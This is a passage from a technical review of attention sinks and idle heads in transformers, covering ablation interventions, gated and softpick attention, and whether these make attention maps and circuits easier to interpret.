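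They fine-tuned three models on long reasoning problems, with and without the balancing term. With it, average scores on six reasoning tests were 0.5 points higher for Qwen3-4B, 1.7 for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Average scores on six long-text tasks were 1.3, 4.7 and 3.5 points higher, respectively. Individual results varied widely. Llama scored 8.8 points higher on one question-answering task and 4.5 lower on another. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so balancing may have improved the models' abilities or only limited the damage that fine-tuning did to their other abilities.

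## Interventions: is a quiet head doing nothing?

Two heads with the same attention map can add vectors of very different lengths to the residual stream. Measuring these lengths helps, but a short vector may affect later layers more than a long one. To find out whether a head matters, researchers change part of its computation in a trained model and see what happens to the model's output.

### What each intervention tests

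Suppose a head gives a sink token $s$ the weight $A_{is}$ at token $i$, and write $r_i$ for its weighted average of values. The four usual interventions change what the head adds to the residual stream by different amounts:

| Intervention | Change in the head's output | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the whole head | $-W_O r_i$ | Whether the model needs anything the head adds |
| Zero the sink's value | $-A_{is} W_O v_s$ | Whether the sink itself adds anything useful |
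| Replace the sink's value with $v'$ | $A_{is} W_O (v' - v_s)$ | Whether it matters which vector the sink supplies |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | $\frac{A_{is}}{1-A_{is}} W_O (r_i - v_s)$ | Whether the head needs the sink as a place to put weight |

Zeroing a no-op sink's tiny value changes almost nothing, but removing attention to the sink scales up whatever else the head reads. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning-of-text token from a model trained with it, the sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and loss rose sharply. Losing the sink could explain the higher loss, so the result doesn't show that the token itself supplied any information. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) weakens the sink by a chosen amount instead of removing it. It adds $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, which multiplies the sink's weight by $\eta$ before the weights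 are rescaled to sum to one.

Zeroing a head can also mislead, because the head may add the same vector at every token and later layers may have learned to depend on it. Zeroing would then do damage even though the head's output carries no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average would do no damage. Similarly, models still work when their massive activations are set to an average, but not when they are set to zero.

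### One head, two kinds of text

Guo and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2024, on the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code (layer 16, head 25). When they set all the head's value vectors to zero, the loss rose markedly on code and barely changed on Wikipedia text.

This is good evidence that the head was idle on encyclopedia text but not useless in general. But Guo and colleagues chose it because its behaviour was easy to describe. They report that many other heads also switch between active and dormant, some under conditions that are harder to describe. We can't tell from one hand-picked head how many heads are idle at once, or whether looking for sinks is a reliable way to find them.

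### Twelve ways to find idle heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied both questions in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They began by noting that a head can produce a tiny output without a first-token sink, for example by spreading its weight over several tokens whose value vectors are small.

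They compared six scores. Two use only attention weights. One is the average weight on the first token, and the other is the average entropy of the weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Two use the lengths of value vectors, either the first token's or the average over all tokens. The last two use the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over the text. Each score also has a version divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, for a total of twelve.

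The scores select quite different heads. When each score was set to select about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads selected by any value or output score were also selected by first-token weight.

To test a score, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question they scored every head afresh and zeroed those beyond a threshold, so the set of silenced heads changed from one question to the next. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Averaging their results by family gives:

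| Models | Heads zeroed, using first-token weight | Heads zeroed, using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo 2 (4 models) | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the results, because it takes the best of eleven scores for each model on the same questions used to judge them. Still, the average output length relative to the layer ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. First-token weight ranked first in only two.

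First-token weight did worst in OLMo 2, whose heads often use a second sink later in the text. Selecting 15% of the heads in one OLMo 2 model required a first-token weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, compared with 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention hardly has a sink there. The thresholds for relative output length varied much less, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

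A head just below the 0.457 threshold counts as "inactive", but its output is nearly half as long as the average in its layer, so it isn't abstaining. The 12% figure is therefore best read as the share of heads the model doesn't need for MMLU, including some with sizeable outputs.

These scores measure length before the output projection, which could enlarge a short vector. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test on three models with the length measured after the projection, and the share of removable heads was almost the same (8.3% against 8.6%). The share depended more on the benchmark. They could zero 21.4% of heads on PIQA and 14.5% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Choosing heads by first-token weight again identified about half as many.

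#### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so the model's probabilities can get a good deal worse before accuracy changes. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing those with the most weight on the beginning-of-text token had almost no effect on MMLU. They then pruned the models by removing the heads with the most weight on that token together. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

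Several heads can do overlapping work, so a model may perform well without any one of them but not without all of them. Pruning also removes the same heads for every text, including texts on which they would have been active. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoid this second problem by choosing which heads to silence for each question, but they measured only accuracy and didn't test generated text, where wrongly silencing one head can disrupt all the text that follows.

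### Heads with an output of exactly zero

Softpick can set all of a head's weights to exactly zero, so there is no need to guess how small an output counts as silence. Zuhri and colleagues ran their trained models on 5 million tokens and called a head dead if, on at least 95% of them, no entry of its output exceeded $10^{-6}$. No heads were dead at the start of training. By the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, 17.2% were dead in the model with 340 million parameters and 42.9% in the one with 1.8 billion. These shares then fell steadily to 9.1% and 20.9% after 100,000 steps. With a looser limit of 0.01, the final shares were 22.7% and 50.4%.

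Zuhri and colleagues then masked the dead heads, which means setting their output to zero:

| Model | Limit for a dead head | Heads below the limit | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | No masking | – | 26.47 | 37.0% |
| | $10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 65.42 | 19.0% |
| | 0.01 | 22.7% | 79.07 | 18.9% |
| 1.8B | No masking | – | 20.94 | 44.5% |
| | $10^{-6}$ | 20.9% | 21.47 | 44.5% |
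| | 0.01 | 50.4% | 21.43 | 43.7% |

The first row for each model appears to be the unmasked baseline. These baseline perplexities don't match the 24.32 and 17.87 that Zuhri and colleagues report for the same models in their main results, so the rows are best compared only with each other. The differences between the small model's rows are far too large for this mismatch to matter.

Masking fewer than a tenth of the small model's heads more than doubled its perplexity and halved its LAMBADA accuracy. Setting an output of $10^{-6}$ to zero can't have such a large effect, so the damage must come from the tokens on which these "dead" heads do act. For each head, those are at most 5% of all tokens.

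A head that acts so rarely can still matter, for two reasons. First, different heads act on different tokens. If 30 heads each act on a random 5% of tokens, the chance that at least one of them acts on a given token is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Second, heads in later layers can copy what a head writes at one token to many other tokens. The fourth head in layer 10 of the small model was silent throughout one sample text but attended to a few specific tokens in two others, so testing it only on the first text would have made it look useless.

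In the large model, masking half the heads raised perplexity by only 2%. Many of those heads may never act, since a softpick head whose scores are all negative gets no gradient and can stay that way. Others may act but duplicate what other heads do. The 95% rule can't separate these cases, because it treats a head silent on 96% of tokens like one silent on all of them. Either way, the large model seems to get little from half its heads, which fits Zuhri and colleagues' suggestion that dead heads are one reason it did worse than its softmax counterpart.

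Exact zeros let us identify when a softpick head is silent, which is hard to establish for a softmax head. We can't tell from them how much the model depends on the head when it is active.

### Two toy tasks, two kinds of sink

A softmax head that attends to a sink may still be outputting something. Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, one that requires heads to add nothing and one that requires them to send the same information everywhere, and compared the sinks that formed.

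In the no-op task, a single head processes sequences of 32 random vectors. At some tokens the layer's output must equal its input, so the head has to add nothing. At the rest the output must be zero, so the head has to cancel the token's own vector. The first token carries no information and doesn't count towards the error. After training, the head gave this token 99.3% of its attention weight where it had to add nothing and 1.2% elsewhere. After the output projection, the first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

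| Change to the first token | Task error | Change in output where the head should add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary value put in its place | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| Attention to it removed | 0.144 | 0.500 |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that whatever value vector sits at the first token reaches the head's output at almost full strength. The output is normally tiny only because that vector is tiny. Some methods for steering trained models make use of this. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one, SinkTrack, that inserts information about the context into the sink.

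In further runs, Fesser and colleagues varied how often the head had to add nothing. Sinks formed fastest when the head had to add nothing at about half the tokens, but they also formed when the share was much smaller or larger. A head also developed a sink when it only had to shrink its output at some tokens rather than bring it to exactly zero.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token that lies furthest along a fixed direction, rotate its vector, and add the result to every token. Heads in both layers learned to put more than 90% of their weight on the selected token, whose value vector had an ordinary size. The unmodified model had an error of 0.048.

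| Intervention | Error, applied in layer 1 | Error, applied in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected token's value set to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Attention to selected token removed | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Another token's value set to zero | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The first row suggests that layer 1 is the more important channel. Fesser and colleagues then replaced the selected token's value with the corresponding value from a different sequence, to see whether the model would broadcast that sequence's vector instead. In layer 2 it did, and the error measured against the other sequence's answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230. In layer 1 the same swap barely helped (1.868). The model therefore needs the sinks in both layers, but only the layer 2 sink carries the vector that ends up in the output, so zeroing alone would have pointed to the wrong layer.

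### Telling the two apart in trained image models

From these tasks Fesser and colleagues took two measurements that they could apply to any head. One is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other tokens' values. The other is the stable rank of the head's update. If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the vectors that the head adds at each token, then

$$\text{stable rank}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

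The ratio is the sum of all the squared entries divided by the portion of that sum along the single strongest direction. It is 1 when every token receives a multiple of the same vector, as with a broadcast sink, and higher when tokens receive vectors that point in different directions.

They applied both measurements to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, the sinks fell into two groups. Those in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, like the no-op sinks in the toy task. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank near 1. OpenAI's image model CLIP also had both kinds.

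To check that the groups really behave differently, Fesser and colleagues intervened on both and measured how much the final representations of the image patches changed:

| Intervention on the sink | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Replaced with the head's average sink value | Little change | Small change |
| Replaced with the sink value from another image | Little change | Small change |
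| Replaced with an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Attention removed | Large change | Large change |

The first row clearly separates the two kinds, which an attention map probably could not do. The second and third rows are more surprising. In the toy task, the broadcast sink carried information specific to each sequence, but in the trained models one image's sink value works nearly as well as another's. These heads aren't idle, but they seem to add much the same vector whatever the image shows, so they act more like a constant bias and pass little information about the image to later layers.

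Some vision transformers have registers, extra trained tokens that the model can use to store information. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, the registers drew most of the attention that sinks among the image patches would otherwise have received. The register sinks again included both kinds, and most were no-op sinks. Someone counting sinks only among the patches would have concluded that the model had largely stopped using sinks.

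### What happened when the heads got gates

An output gate lets a head output nothing without a no-op sink, so gates should remove no-op sinks and leave broadcast sinks alone. To test this, Fesser and colleagues trained versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, from scratch on ImageNet. Besides gates, they tried a global pathway, which pools all the tokens into one vector and adds it back to each token without using attention. They combined this pathway with a penalty on any part of attention's update that is the same for every token, to push shared information out of the heads.

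The table gives the number of sinks per image and two measures of how useful the model's features are: accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and a mean overlap score for labelling regions of VOC images.

| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | All sinks | ImageNet | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
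| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

Gates eliminated the no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became about forty times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that making it easy for heads to suppress their output shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks. The model with the fewest sinks also did worst on both tests, so a low sink count does not indicate a better model.

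These results are tentative. Each row comes from one training run, stopped after 50 of a planned 100 epochs. Sinks were rare in all four models. Even in the gated model, only about 1% of the 368 heads had one on a typical image. A head counts as having a sink if at least 90% of tokens give at least half their attention to the same token. Under a stricter rule that requires this of every token, the ordinary model has so few no-op sinks (0.02 per image) that their disappearance can't be seen, but broadcast sinks still rise from 0.02 to 1.56. The models with the global pathway also started training with much larger scaling factors on their layers, which makes them harder to compare with the other two.

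The label "broadcast" has a more basic problem, which is that the counting rule uses attention weights and the length of the value vector but ignores the gate that later multiplies the head's output. If a gated head puts all its weight on a token with an ordinary value vector and then closes its gate, it adds nothing, but the rule still counts a broadcast sink. Training needn't shrink the value vector in such a head, because the gate already silences the output. Some of the 3.80 could therefore come from heads that abstain by closing their gates. The fall to 0.53 in the last row doesn't settle this, because the penalty acts on the attention update before the gate and would discourage these sinks whether the gates were open or closed. Zeroing the sink values in the gated model would show how many of these sinks affect its output.

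The evidence that computation can move is stronger in the toy broadcast task, where Fesser and colleagues tested it directly. When they added only the global pathway, little changed, and layer 2 still gave 70% of its attention to the selected token. When they also added the penalty, that share fell to 0.8% and the sink vanished, but the model still broadcast with only a somewhat higher error (0.365 against 0.309). Removing layer 2's attention update now made no difference, while removing its global pathway raised the error to 1.654. The model was now broadcasting through the global pathway, which the attention map doesn't show.

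Letting heads output nothing may remove one kind of sink and encourage another, or move computation out of the heads. So a lower sink count is weak evidence that a model has become simpler, unless someone has also checked where the old computation went.

### Do language models do the same?

No one seems to have published a comparable count of no-op and broadcast sinks in language models with and without gates. Existing results for gated language models, such as those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, cover sink rates, massive activations and perplexity, none of which would reveal a shift from one kind of sink to the other. Gates even seem to have opposite effects on the total number of sinks in language models and ViT-L, since they removed most first-token sinks from the former but multiplied sinks in the latter.

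There is reason to expect attention sinks to behave differently in vision transformers than in models that read from left to right. Every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other, so any token can gather information about the whole image and pass it on. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the same special token, a sink there can pass on only a constant.

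Some sinks in language models do seem to add something to a head's output, though. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in every head of Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy fell. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue that sinks later in the text write a shared "tag" onto the tokens that attend to them.

Their simplest example is a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator, whose position varies. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends to it and receives the same large value in one coordinate. In the second layer, the last token attends only to numbers with that large value and averages them. The separator always supplies the same vector, but only the numbers after it receive that vector, so it marks which side of the separator each number is on. A head of this kind would look idle on an attention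 map, and replacing the sink's value with its average over many texts would do no harm. Only zeroing the value would show that the model needs it for the task.

In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs formed two groups according to which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This suggests that the tag persists, but not that later layers use it. They also tried several pruning methods that halved the model's size. The method that preserved sinks best was about as accurate as the others when the prompt contained no worked examples, and became more accurate than them as examples were added. This is what one would expect if tags help a model keep the examples apart. But pruning changes weights throughout the model, so the loss of sinks may not explain the difference in accuracy. Zhang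 and colleagues expect that the first-token sink mostly serves to switch heads off, and attribute tagging to the later sinks.

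## Are the heads easier to read? Maps, weights and circuits

Interventions can settle whether a head matters, but each one requires running the model again. Reading what a head does from its attention map or trained weights would be much quicker, and several papers suggest that heads are easier to read when they can output nothing. "Easier to read" could mean that the map looks sparser, that a token's attention weight better indicates how much the token contributes, that it is easier to tell when the head is active, or that researchers can find circuits that are smaller or more faithful to the full model. The evidence on the first three is reasonably good for some variants, but there is very little evidence on circuits.

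### Sparser maps

Softpick makes attention maps much sparser. In the 340-million-parameter model, more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero, so a query that can attend to 500 tokens gives weight to only about three on average. Zuhri and colleagues counted the zeros on ten samples of text and inspected the maps for three inputs. They call the maps "more interpretable and visually legible", but didn't test whether someone reading a map could predict how the head affects the model's output.

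A clean-looking map can also mislead. Plotting software often stretches the colour scale to fit the largest weight in a map, so a weight of 0.06 in one map can look as bright as 0.9 in another. Softpick's retrieval heads, which pick out a single token, can give that token a very small weight, so Zuhri and colleagues direct readers to the colour bars.

They also suggest that sparse maps could help attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema that multiplies the maps of successive layers to estimate how much each input token reaches the output. Rollout normally treats each row as proportions that sum to one. Rescaling softpick's rows to sum to one would give a row with a small total the same weight as any other, and a row of zeros can't be rescaled. Leaving the rows as they are works better, but rollout would still ignore the lengths of the value vectors.

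Researchers debated how far to trust attention weights well before softpick. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often did not match other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the trained weights can be informative even if other weights would have worked, and that whether they explain a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation.

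Exact zeros help with part of this problem. Moving a weight of $\delta$ from token $j$ to token $l$ changes the head's output by $\delta\, W_O (v_l - v_j)$, which is zero if the two value vectors are equal. More generally, if a softmax head has 64-dimensional value vectors and attends to more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than equations to determine them, so other positive weights with the same sum always give the same output. But if softpick leaves only three non-zero weights, and the three value vectors are linearly independent, no other weighting of those three tokens gives the same output.

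Even a unique set of weights doesn't show that later layers use what the head adds. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes attention maps as correlational evidence for this reason. They are useful for generating hypotheses, which then need to be tested, for example by ablation. Zuhri and colleagues expect that heads that stay inactive until triggered will be easier to identify and safe to prune. Their maps support the claim that these heads are easier to identify, but masking such heads more than doubled the small model's perplexity.

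### From weights to contributions

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no retraining, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the residual stream at token $i$, so the part that comes from token $j$ has length

$$\|A_{ij} W_O v_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|W_O v_j\|$$

Plotting these lengths instead of the weights makes a no-op sink fade from the map, because its value vector is tiny, but a broadcast sink stays visible. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator token contributes little by this measure despite the large weight it receives. One multiplication therefore removes much of the clutter from an ordinary model's map that softpick removes by retraining.

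However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction, and long vectors from two tokens can cancel. To account for this, one can measure the component of each token's contribution in the direction of the head's total output. These components add up to the output's length.

Su and colleagues write that attention sinks make interpretation harder, among other problems. A learned sink logit helps somewhat. In Wang's models, it moved attention away from tokens with short value vectors, so the raw attention weights reflect each token's contribution better than they do under softmax. It is still worth multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector.

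The table compares the variants on maps, weights and activity. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

| Head | Exact zeros in the map | Length of token $j$'s contribution | Sign that the head is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Only from rounding | $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | Most weight on tokens with tiny value vectors |
| Off-by-one or sink logit | Only from rounding | $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | Row total near zero |
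| Clipped softmax | Weights below the cut-off | $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | Row total near zero, or a no-op sink |
| Softpick | Nearly all weights | $A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | Row total at or near zero |
| Gate per head | Only from rounding | $g_i A_{ij}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$ | Gate near zero |
| Gate per dimension | Only from rounding | $A_{ij}\lVert W_O (g_i \odot v_j)\rVert$ | All gate values near zero |

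### Telling when a head is active

A row total or gate near zero (last column) means a short output vector, but a high total or gate doesn't guarantee a long one, because the weight may be on tokens with tiny value vectors.

Measuring the length of the head's output vector works in every kind of model, but requires a cut-off below which the head counts as outputting nothing. Softpick doesn't need a cut-off, which is its clearest advantage for anyone studying individual heads.

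The tokens at which a head's output gate opens might also suggest what the head is for. *What Layers When* (2025) is the nearest published attempt to read gates this way. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to skip unneeded computation, then plotted the average gate value for every token and layer to see whether these values are useful for interpretation. But each gate covers a whole attention or feed-forward layer, so the plots can't distinguish individual heads. No one seems to have used output gates to label individual heads, although StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash has one gate per head and its weights are public.

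### A head that compares nesting depth with its sink logit

Circuits are a more demanding test of understanding, because a correct account of a circuit should predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The most detailed example with a learned sink logit comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Neurons with fewer connections should be easier to trace.

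They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15. A channel is a single entry of a vector, and removing it means freezing it at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from the model badly damaged performance on the task.

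Some of these models have a learned sink logit in every head. In one of them, Gao and colleagues traced how the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. Head 125 in layer 2 combines these channels into one value, which is active at open brackets. Its queries are almost zero, so every token gets about the same score and the head simply averages this value over the text so far. It writes the average to another channel, which serves as a measure of list depth.
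3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. In a flat list its scores are far below its sink logit, so it outputs almost nothing. In a nested list they are far above it, and the head writes a positive value that leads the model to predict two brackets.

Head 80 turns a continuous quantity into something close to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees $n$ tokens whose keys all give the same score $s$. Its total attention weight is then

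$$\sigma(s + \ln n - s_{\text{sink}})$$

With 20 tokens and a sink logit of 6, the attention weights on the tokens sum to 0.05 if every token scores 0, and to 0.95 if every token scores 6. The head's near-zero output is useful to the model here because it means the list is not nested.

This account predicts two mistakes, because head 125 measures how common open brackets are in the text so far, which only approximates depth. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model add an extra closing bracket, and they do. A very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues observed this in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability.

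These three steps simplify the circuit. Gao and colleagues left out a later attention layer that amplifies the depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. Replacing that layer's contribution with a linear function of the original signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for removing it, so the simplification looks mostly harmless. The circuit's six channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the model. Each circuit that Gao and colleagues studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and they think such a circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

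### What "cleaner" rests on

Gao and colleagues write that sink logits lead to "cleaner attention circuits" and barely affect loss. The experiment they cite supports only the claim about loss. It plots pretraining loss against learning rate for models of three widths, with and without sink logits, and they don't report circuit sizes for the same comparison. Their remark about circuits is still some evidence, since they had examined many of them, but readers can't check it from the published results.

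Sink logits could also make circuits look smaller simply because the size measure leaves them out. Gao and colleagues count neurons, channels and the non-zero weights that connect them. A sink logit is a single number attached to a head and is none of these. An ordinary softmax head could make the same comparison by using a real token as its threshold, but the channels that produce that token's key would be counted. Switching to a sink logit would therefore lower the count even if the algorithm stayed the same. Some of that reduction would still make the circuit easier to read, because the reader would look up one number instead of tracing a key.

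The simplest circuit in the paper comes from a model without sink logits. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type as a positive value for double quotes or a negative value for single ones. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections, of which it uses 9. In ordinary code, one channel that the head writes to is close to zero outside strings, probably because most tokens have a value near zero there. Gao and colleagues chose this channel as an especially clear case. It shows that sparse values can give a softmax head another way to output nothing.

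### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can perform a task without reflecting how the full model performs it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and then looks for such cases. In one model, a head attends from the last token to a person's name so that the model can choose between "he" and "she". In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still works because the only values left in it respond to names. Someone who studied only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the head averages over tokens in the full model.

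Another test used prompts with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first name. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits that pruning found were almost always wrong. Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense version of the task, in which the model had to answer "is" for men and "when" for women.

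These failures come from the pruning method and, according to the post, don't count against weight-sparse training itself. The post's pruning also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because its predictions held in the full model. If head 125 selected particular tokens instead of averaging, there would be no obvious reason for long lists to cause errors.

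Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task in advance. They ask when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, and a language model writes a short rule describing the tokens where predictions change most. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored under rule $f$, the rule recovers this share of the damage:

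$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

A weight passes if restoring it only where its rule applies recovers at least 75%, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of non-zero weights passed reliably on new text. In two models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one.

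The test covered only feed-forward weights, so it provides no evidence about attention, but the same procedure would suit attention heads well. One could write a rule for when a head's gate opens, restore the head's output only where the rule applies, and compare the results with those for an ungated head.

### Sparse attention added after training

No one seems to have compared circuits in two models that differ only in the softmax variant or the gate. The closest experiment takes existing models and makes their attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from GPT-2 and OLMo-7B and added a switch to every pair of tokens:

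$$m_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{new weight} = m_{ij} A_{ij}$$

Each switch $m_{ij}$ is open (1) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and closed (0) otherwise. Softmax runs before the switches are applied, and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a row can sum to anything from zero to one and a head can output nothing. Training then reduces the expected number of open switches while the loss stays near a chosen target.

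GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. For GPT-2, trained on 64-token texts, this leaves fewer than ten connections per head, so the average head adds nothing at more than 50 of the 64 tokens. Loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo. OLmo's perplexity therefore rose by about 5%, a larger increase than most of the softmax variants cause.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved 90% of that preference. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. On a copying task, the remaining heads had a well-known pattern in which each token attends to an earlier one at a fixed distance. This ranking doesn't search for combinations of components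 that happen to give the right answer, so it is less prone to the failures that the LessWrong post found.

This is good evidence that attention can become easier to analyse with a small increase in loss. It is weaker evidence that letting heads abstain helps, because the training also penalised every connection. Testing a model with the same penalty but attention rows that must sum to one would help separate the two effects, as would testing a model with a sink logit and no penalty.

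Models with simpler circuits are not always sparser. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small models in which only the most active neurons and attention units can operate at any time. These models had more localised circuits than ordinary models but were less sparse overall. A count of zeros, such as the one for softpick, is therefore not a reliable measure of how simple a model's circuits are.

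### Reading heads through features

Some researchers explain attention in models as they are, without making it sparse first. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work with features, directions in the residual stream that stand for recognisable properties of the text. If the vector entering a head at token $i$ is a sum of features $f_a$, and the one at token $j$ is a sum of features $h_b$, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

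$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K h_b)$$

The largest terms show which properties of the two tokens make the head attend. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic add this information to graphs that trace how features influence one another on the way to an output. Gao and colleagues object that the result is rarely a simple circuit, because many heads together move each feature.

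The modified heads should make this kind of tracing somewhat easier. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so explaining why an ordinary head attends to token $j$ rather than its sink requires the features of both tokens. A learned sink logit is a fixed number, so only the features behind $s_{ij}$ need explaining. The advantage may be small in practice, since the first token's score was already nearly constant in the GPT-2 and OLMo heads that earlier studies examined. An output gate is even simpler to trace. The value inside its sigmoid is $w \cdot x_i + b$, so each feature of the current token contributes separately and there are no pairs to consider. No published study appears to have tested either advantage.

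Interpretability methods can make some progress on heads that use ordinary softmax. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small, interpretable groups of directions in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which both use it. The method first recovered the right groups in trained heads whose features were known in advance. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another method, training a layer with many more heads to imitate an existing attention layer. Some versions encouraged sparse attention patterns, and early results included some interpretable heads.

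### Do the findings transfer?

Findings about a modified model may not describe the heads of a standard one. Gates can shift work from one kind of sink to another, as they seem to have done in vision transformers, so a gated head may look tidy because some of its work now happens elsewhere. Weight-sparse models differ even more from standard ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and don't expect them to match frontier models.

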